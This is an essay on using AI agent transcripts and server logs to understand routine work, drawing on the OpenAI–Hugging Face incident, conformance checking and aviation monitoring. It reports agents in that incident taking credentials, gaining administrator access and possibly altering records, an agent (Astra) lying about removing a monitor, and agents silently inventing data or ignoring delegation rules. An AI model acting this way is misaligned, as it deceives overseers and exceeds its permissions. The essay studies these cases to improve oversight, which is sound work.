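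Hugging Face investigated the incident using records on its own servers. It recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), a summary on a personal website. On 28 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline that Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the published version may not rest on Hugging Face's logs alone.

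OpenAI and Hugging Face had collected evidence separately before they connected the cases. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. This agreement is stronger evidence than a longer transcript would have been, because the agents could have hidden the link only by falsifying both companies' records in matching ways.

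Server logs of this kind can show which requests arrived and what they did, even if an agent's transcript has been altered, but not that the agents were looking for a scorer or that one had refused to join in. Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack, and on the transcripts for the agents' reasons and how they organised themselves.

Storing logs at another company protects them only if the agents can't write to them there. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so they may have been able to change some of its records too.

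A firm can arrange this for ordinary work without involving a second company. In the billing example, the test service could keep its own list of the tests it ran, in storage the agent has no permission to change. If the transcript showed a full run of the suite and the service listed only the 48 invoice tests, a simple program could flag the mismatch without reading the agent's reasoning.

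## What an organisation can learn about ordinary work from transcripts

Organisations mostly study work after it has gone wrong. Hollnagel points out that after an accident they often have to explain how people were working, but hardly anyone asks when the work succeeds. The Hugging Face inquiry fits this pattern, since nobody would have spent $400,000 in credits on the transcripts of a test that ended without incident.

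Looking only at failures also makes them harder to explain. Suppose a company examines ten failed runs and finds that the agent took the same shortcut in nine of them. If agents also take that shortcut in 90% of successful runs, it doesn't explain the failures and may be how the work usually gets done. A company that read only the failed runs could mistake the shortcut for the cause.

Transcripts make this comparison easy because the software records each run before anyone knows how it will end. But systems that learn from logs tend to start from failures. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes how logs can feed back into an agent's instructions. In its examples, a failed tool call leads to a note in the agent's memory, repeated failures mark an instruction for revision, and a delay makes the software take another route.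 A run that succeeded in an unusual way would trigger none of these changes.

Studies of everyday use can find patterns that incident reports would not contain. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 real sessions, cites two such studies. Tang and colleagues found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine their request as the agent works. Baumann and colleagues found that only 44% of the code agents write survives into the final version. Using an agent therefore usually involves more than handing over a task and collecting the result, even when the session ends well.

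### From a log to a description of work

Learning about routine work from a log requires turning a long list of actions into a description. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* and used it to compare agents with people. They hired three experienced freelancers for each of 16 tasks, 48 in all, and used a program to log their mouse and keyboard actions and take screenshots. People's computer work can therefore be recorded in detail too, but an employer has to install a program to do it, while an agent's software produces a log automatically. The recordings of people also contained nothing like a reasoning trace.

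The tool works in several steps:

1. It merges trivial actions, such as single keystrokes. This cut the average human recording from about 5,831 actions to 981.
2. It splits the recording wherever the screen changes sharply, for example when a worker moves from a browser to a program for writing code.
3. A language model joins neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose. Widening a column, putting the header in bold and adding borders become "apply formatting to data sheet".
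4. The model names the goal of each piece and groups the pieces into larger steps, until one step covers the whole task.
5. To compare two workers, a model matches their steps and the researchers correct the matches by hand.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled the steps in the human and agent recordings, then judged that 92.8% of the human steps and 95.6% of the agent steps fitted their labels. These figures alone would be weak evidence because the same model wrote and judged the labels, but the researchers checked its verdicts by hand and found substantial agreement.

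Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, that records with the same structure do not necessarily have the same meaning. For example, two agents might both have a step called "verify the output" even though one recalculated every figure and the other checked only that the file existed.

### People and agents on the same tasks

The 16 tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, one on GPT-4o and one on Claude Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues count these as four frameworks. The study dates from 2025, so its speed and quality results are a poor guide to current agents.

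Agents and people worked alike in broad outline. They shared 83.0% of their steps and nearly always took the shared steps in the same order. But people used Excel, PowerPoint and design software, whereas agents wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos. When the steps were compared in more detail, the agents' steps matched those of people who also wrote programs 34.9% of the time, but matched those of people who didn't only 7.1% of the time. A manager could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether agents work like employees, depending on how detailed the description is.

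Agents took 88.3% less time than freelancers on the tasks that both completed successfully. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude, though someone might still have to check its work. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

Some of the failures were hard to see from the finished product. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read them, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible numbers and did not mention this, even in its reasoning. Another struggled to read the company reports a user had supplied, and searched the web for reports to use instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to make things up if it rewards them for producing a result but doesn't check the steps or the quality.

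The tool that described the work did not reliably show when an agent had made up data. In one case, it labelled a step "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", which matched the instruction, but the agent had made up five entries and exported them to Excel. Anyone reading the summary would have had to open the underlying actions to find this out.

In the recordings of successful human work, two of the three people who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, though nobody had asked them to. None of the agents did. A company could learn from this that its instructions leave out something its staff take for granted. People also checked their work as they went and, on long tasks, reread the instructions.

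In a small demonstration, the researchers gave an agent a description of how a person had handled the bills, opening each one and copying its data before combining the results. The agent then completed the task correctly. A similar description didn't help an agent that couldn't navigate to the right files, probably because it already had the right procedure but couldn't carry it out.

About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, but people who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct the results. An agent's transcript would omit most of that extra work, since the person does it elsewhere.

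### Checking work against a procedure

Process mining is a set of techniques for analysing the event logs that business software keeps. One of them, conformance checking, compares each logged case with the process the organisation prescribes. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) explains the main methods, including alignment, which finds the permitted sequence of steps closest to what happened, then counts the steps that are missing or added.

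As an invented example, suppose a shop's agent handles refunds. It must look up the order, check the payment and the delivery in either order, get approval, and then pay or refuse. The software scores each run as follows:

fitness = 1 − (departures ÷ departures in the worst case)

The worst case counts every step the agent took as added and every prescribed step as missing. The shortest permitted sequence has five steps, so the worst case for a four-step run is nine departures. A four-step run that only omits approval has one departure, which gives it a fitness of 1 − 1/9, or 0.89.

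| What the agent did | Runs | Departure | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up, payment, delivery, approval, pay | 900 | None | 1.00 |
| Look up, delivery, payment, pay | 80 | Approval missing | 0.89 |
| Look up, payment, delivery, approval, pay, thank customer | 20 | Message added | 0.91 |

The agent paid 8% of the refunds without approval, but the average score over all 1,000 runs is still 0.989, which might please a manager. The score also drops almost as much for a thank-you message as for a missing approval.

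*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing weighted rules about agents' transcripts. If an approval rule has a weight of 10 and four other rules have a weight of 1 each, a run that breaks only the approval rule scores 1 − 10/14, or 0.29. But the designer chooses the weights, so the score depends on the designer's opinion of which rules matter. The paper's software can also block a tool call that breaks a rule. When it did this and warned the agent, five of the seven models tested followed the rules better.

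Conformance checking is still not common in practice, according to Rehse and colleagues, partly because organisations may lack a written model of the process. Agents may be easier to check, because people tend to write more down for them. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe a long project for a colleague and for an AI. The professionals gave the colleague broad aims and the AI rigid, detailed steps. They did not run these instructions, so a company that checks agents against similar ones has a precise standard, but it is based on how someone expected the work to go.

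The method has already found agents departing from their instructions in ways that nobody would have noticed from the answers. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, gave a toy calculator the same sum 290 times. Its manager agent was told to delegate the arithmetic and never to call the tools itself, but in most runs it called them anyway. The researchers concluded that the developer should define the manager with an explicitly empty list of tools. They also advise running enough repetitions to catch rare behaviour. With 290 runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing any path that the agents take about 1% of the time.

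### What a departure means

A count of departures can't show whether the agent adapted sensibly or made a mistake. In the refund example, the approval system may have been down while another rule required an answer within the hour. Or the agent may have treated approval as optional. The table would show the same 80 runs in either case, although the full transcripts might show the outage.

Even then, the manager would need to know why the rule exists. If the shop requires approval in order to catch fraud, paying small refunds to long-standing customers without it during an outage may be reasonable. If its auditors require approval for every payment, the agent should have waited. An agent's instructions often contain a rule without the reason for it, and the person who wrote the rule may have left.

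A log also doesn't contain options that the agent never considered, such as asking a supervisor to approve the refund by phone. Following the procedure doesn't guarantee good work either. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an automated analysis of expert-level exam questions. An agent used a program and got the answer wrong in 112 runs, and in 94 of these the program ran without errors but was based on the wrong mathematics. In 19 runs the agent cross-checked its answer without catching the mistake, and a conformance check would have recorded those cross-checks as completed.

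Hollnagel recommends learning from the gap between plan and practice. He objects both to forcing work to fit the plan and to rewriting the plan to fit the work, since conditions will change again. This is a reason for caution about also using AgentLTL's score as a training reward. If the designer misjudged a rule, training on the score could remove a useful adaptation before anyone asked why agents were making it.

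### Following up with the crew

Airlines have long learned from recordings of routine work. In flight data monitoring, an airline collects data such as speed, height and control movements from its ordinary flights, and software flags events such as an unusually fast approach to the runway. International standards require operators of large aeroplanes to have such a programme and keep it non-punitive.

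Flight data can show that an approach was fast but not that an air traffic controller had asked the crew to keep their speed up. Many airlines therefore have a trusted intermediary, often another pilot, who can contact the crew in confidence and ask what happened. If several crews describe the same request at the same airport, the airline can raise it with air traffic control instead of retraining its pilots.

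An agent can't supply this kind of context if the text it received didn't include it. The people who set the task or wrote the rule are the closest equivalent of the crew and may be able to supply it, so a company that finds an odd departure should ask them.

The company can also question the agent, but the answer may be false, as when Astra denied removing a monitor. It is more useful to ask the agent to point to passages that a person can check. The resilience engineer David Woods reports a finding, in the 2025 slide deck *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, that AI explanations did not improve how well people and AI performed together. Airlines protect what pilots tell them so that pilots will keep talking. An agent's answers may need protection for a different reason, because if the company used them to train the agent, it might just learn which answers people prefer.

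A company can put an agent back in the same situation many times, which an airline can't do with a crew. If the shop restored everything to the moment before the agent paid without approval and ran it 50 times from there, the agent might pay in 30 runs, wait in 15 and contact a supervisor in 5. The manager would then learn about two alternatives that the original transcript may not have mentioned. As with the billing agent's time limit, the shop could then change the suspected cause, here by switching the approval system back on.

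Rerunning a recorded session is harder when a person took part. Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, note that the agent may take a different path, and the person's next message will then no longer fit. They used a language model to play the person, working from a summary of what the real developer had asked for. They also needed the original files. Of 8,866 public sessions, only 206 remained after they removed those they could not reproduce or had no use for, such as sessions without code changes. An employer that keeps its own files should be able to reproduce a larger share, but only if it plans for this before the work takes place.

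### Revising instructions from transcripts

Some evidence shows that people can use what they learn from transcripts to improve agents. Manglik and colleagues built a system in which some agents read a sample of transcripts and propose patterns, and others test each pattern against every transcript. They gave the resulting report to six software engineers, who had 90 minutes to improve the scaffolding of an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six other engineers received a report from a simpler system.

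The original agent completed 27.0% of the test tasks. The engineers' versions averaged 57.4% with the new system's report and 43.2% with the simpler one. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but no engineers worked without a report, so the study can't show how much they would have improved the agent on their own. In a separate automated test, a coding agent that saw neither transcripts nor a report raised a spreadsheet agent's score from 41–44% to 78%. With the new system's reports, the score reached 84%, so most of the improvement in that test did not require transcripts.

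The engineers' results were also much weaker on a harder set of professional tasks. The original agent completed 19.4% of them, while the engineers' versions averaged 20.5% with the new report and 18.4% with the simpler one (eight engineers in each group). People may find a pattern in the transcripts without knowing how to fix it.

Huang and colleagues studied ordinary sessions between developers and coding agents and wrote standing instructions for new tasks from them. Instructions drawn from all 13 developers raised the average score from 65.3 to 68.4 out of 100. Instructions drawn from the same developer's earlier sessions gave 67.6, which was not a reliable improvement, and those drawn from another developer's sessions gave 67.8. On this evidence, transcripts are more useful for identifying habits that many people share than one person's preferences. The gains were small, though, and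 language models both played the developers and judged the work.

### When the picture goes out of date

Hollnagel calls work-as-done a "moving target" because conditions, demands and resources rarely stay the same. With agents, the worker can change too. When a company switches to a new model, every agent that uses it may start working differently on the same day, whereas replacing one nurse leaves the rest of a hospital ward working as before.

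Changing the model an agent runs on can change how it does a task. Wang and colleagues found that OpenHands designed a web page by drawing an image when it ran on GPT-4o and by writing HTML, the standard language for web pages, when it ran on Claude. Revised instructions may also stop helping when the model changes. In Huang and colleagues' tests, personalised instructions raised the average score for some combinations of models and lowered it for others.

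New instructions can also change how agents work without much effect on the results. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of how developers revise instruction files for coding agents, cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on 49 programming tasks. Adding instruction files changed how agents behaved but had almost no effect on how many tasks they completed. A manager who watched only the completion rate would have missed the change.

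Dashboards can conceal a change for weeks. Suppose the shop's dashboard shows an average for the past 90 days, and the agent used to skip approval in 8% of refunds. A new model arrives and skips it in 40%. Nine days later, if the number of refunds per day is steady, the dashboard shows:

(81 × 8% + 9 × 40%) ÷ 90 = 11.2%

The manager sees a slight increase, while the agent now pays two refunds in five without approval. Aviation has had similar trouble with automation. Woods cites a re-analysis of 18 incidents and accidents, which found that changes in how automated systems were configured could be hidden from the crew or poorly communicated.

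A dashboard can become a new form of work-as-imagined even when nothing has changed, because its categories, like those of a monitor, reflect somebody's earlier ideas about the work. Managers may trust the dashboard's figures more than a procedure because the figures come from real transcripts, but they may never see the work behind them. Woods warns that people need new ways of seeing what is going on when they monitor automation that is monitoring other automation.

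To keep its understanding of the work current, a company can record which model, instructions and tools produced each transcript, and calculate separate averages for the periods before and after any of them changes. It can also run a fixed set of routine tasks before and after each update and compare both the steps and the results. Each month, managers can read a few complete, randomly chosen transcripts of successful work with someone who knows the job. In the refund example, 30 random transcripts would have about a 92% chance of including at least one refund made without approval, and the person who knows the job might be able to explain why the approval system keeps failing.
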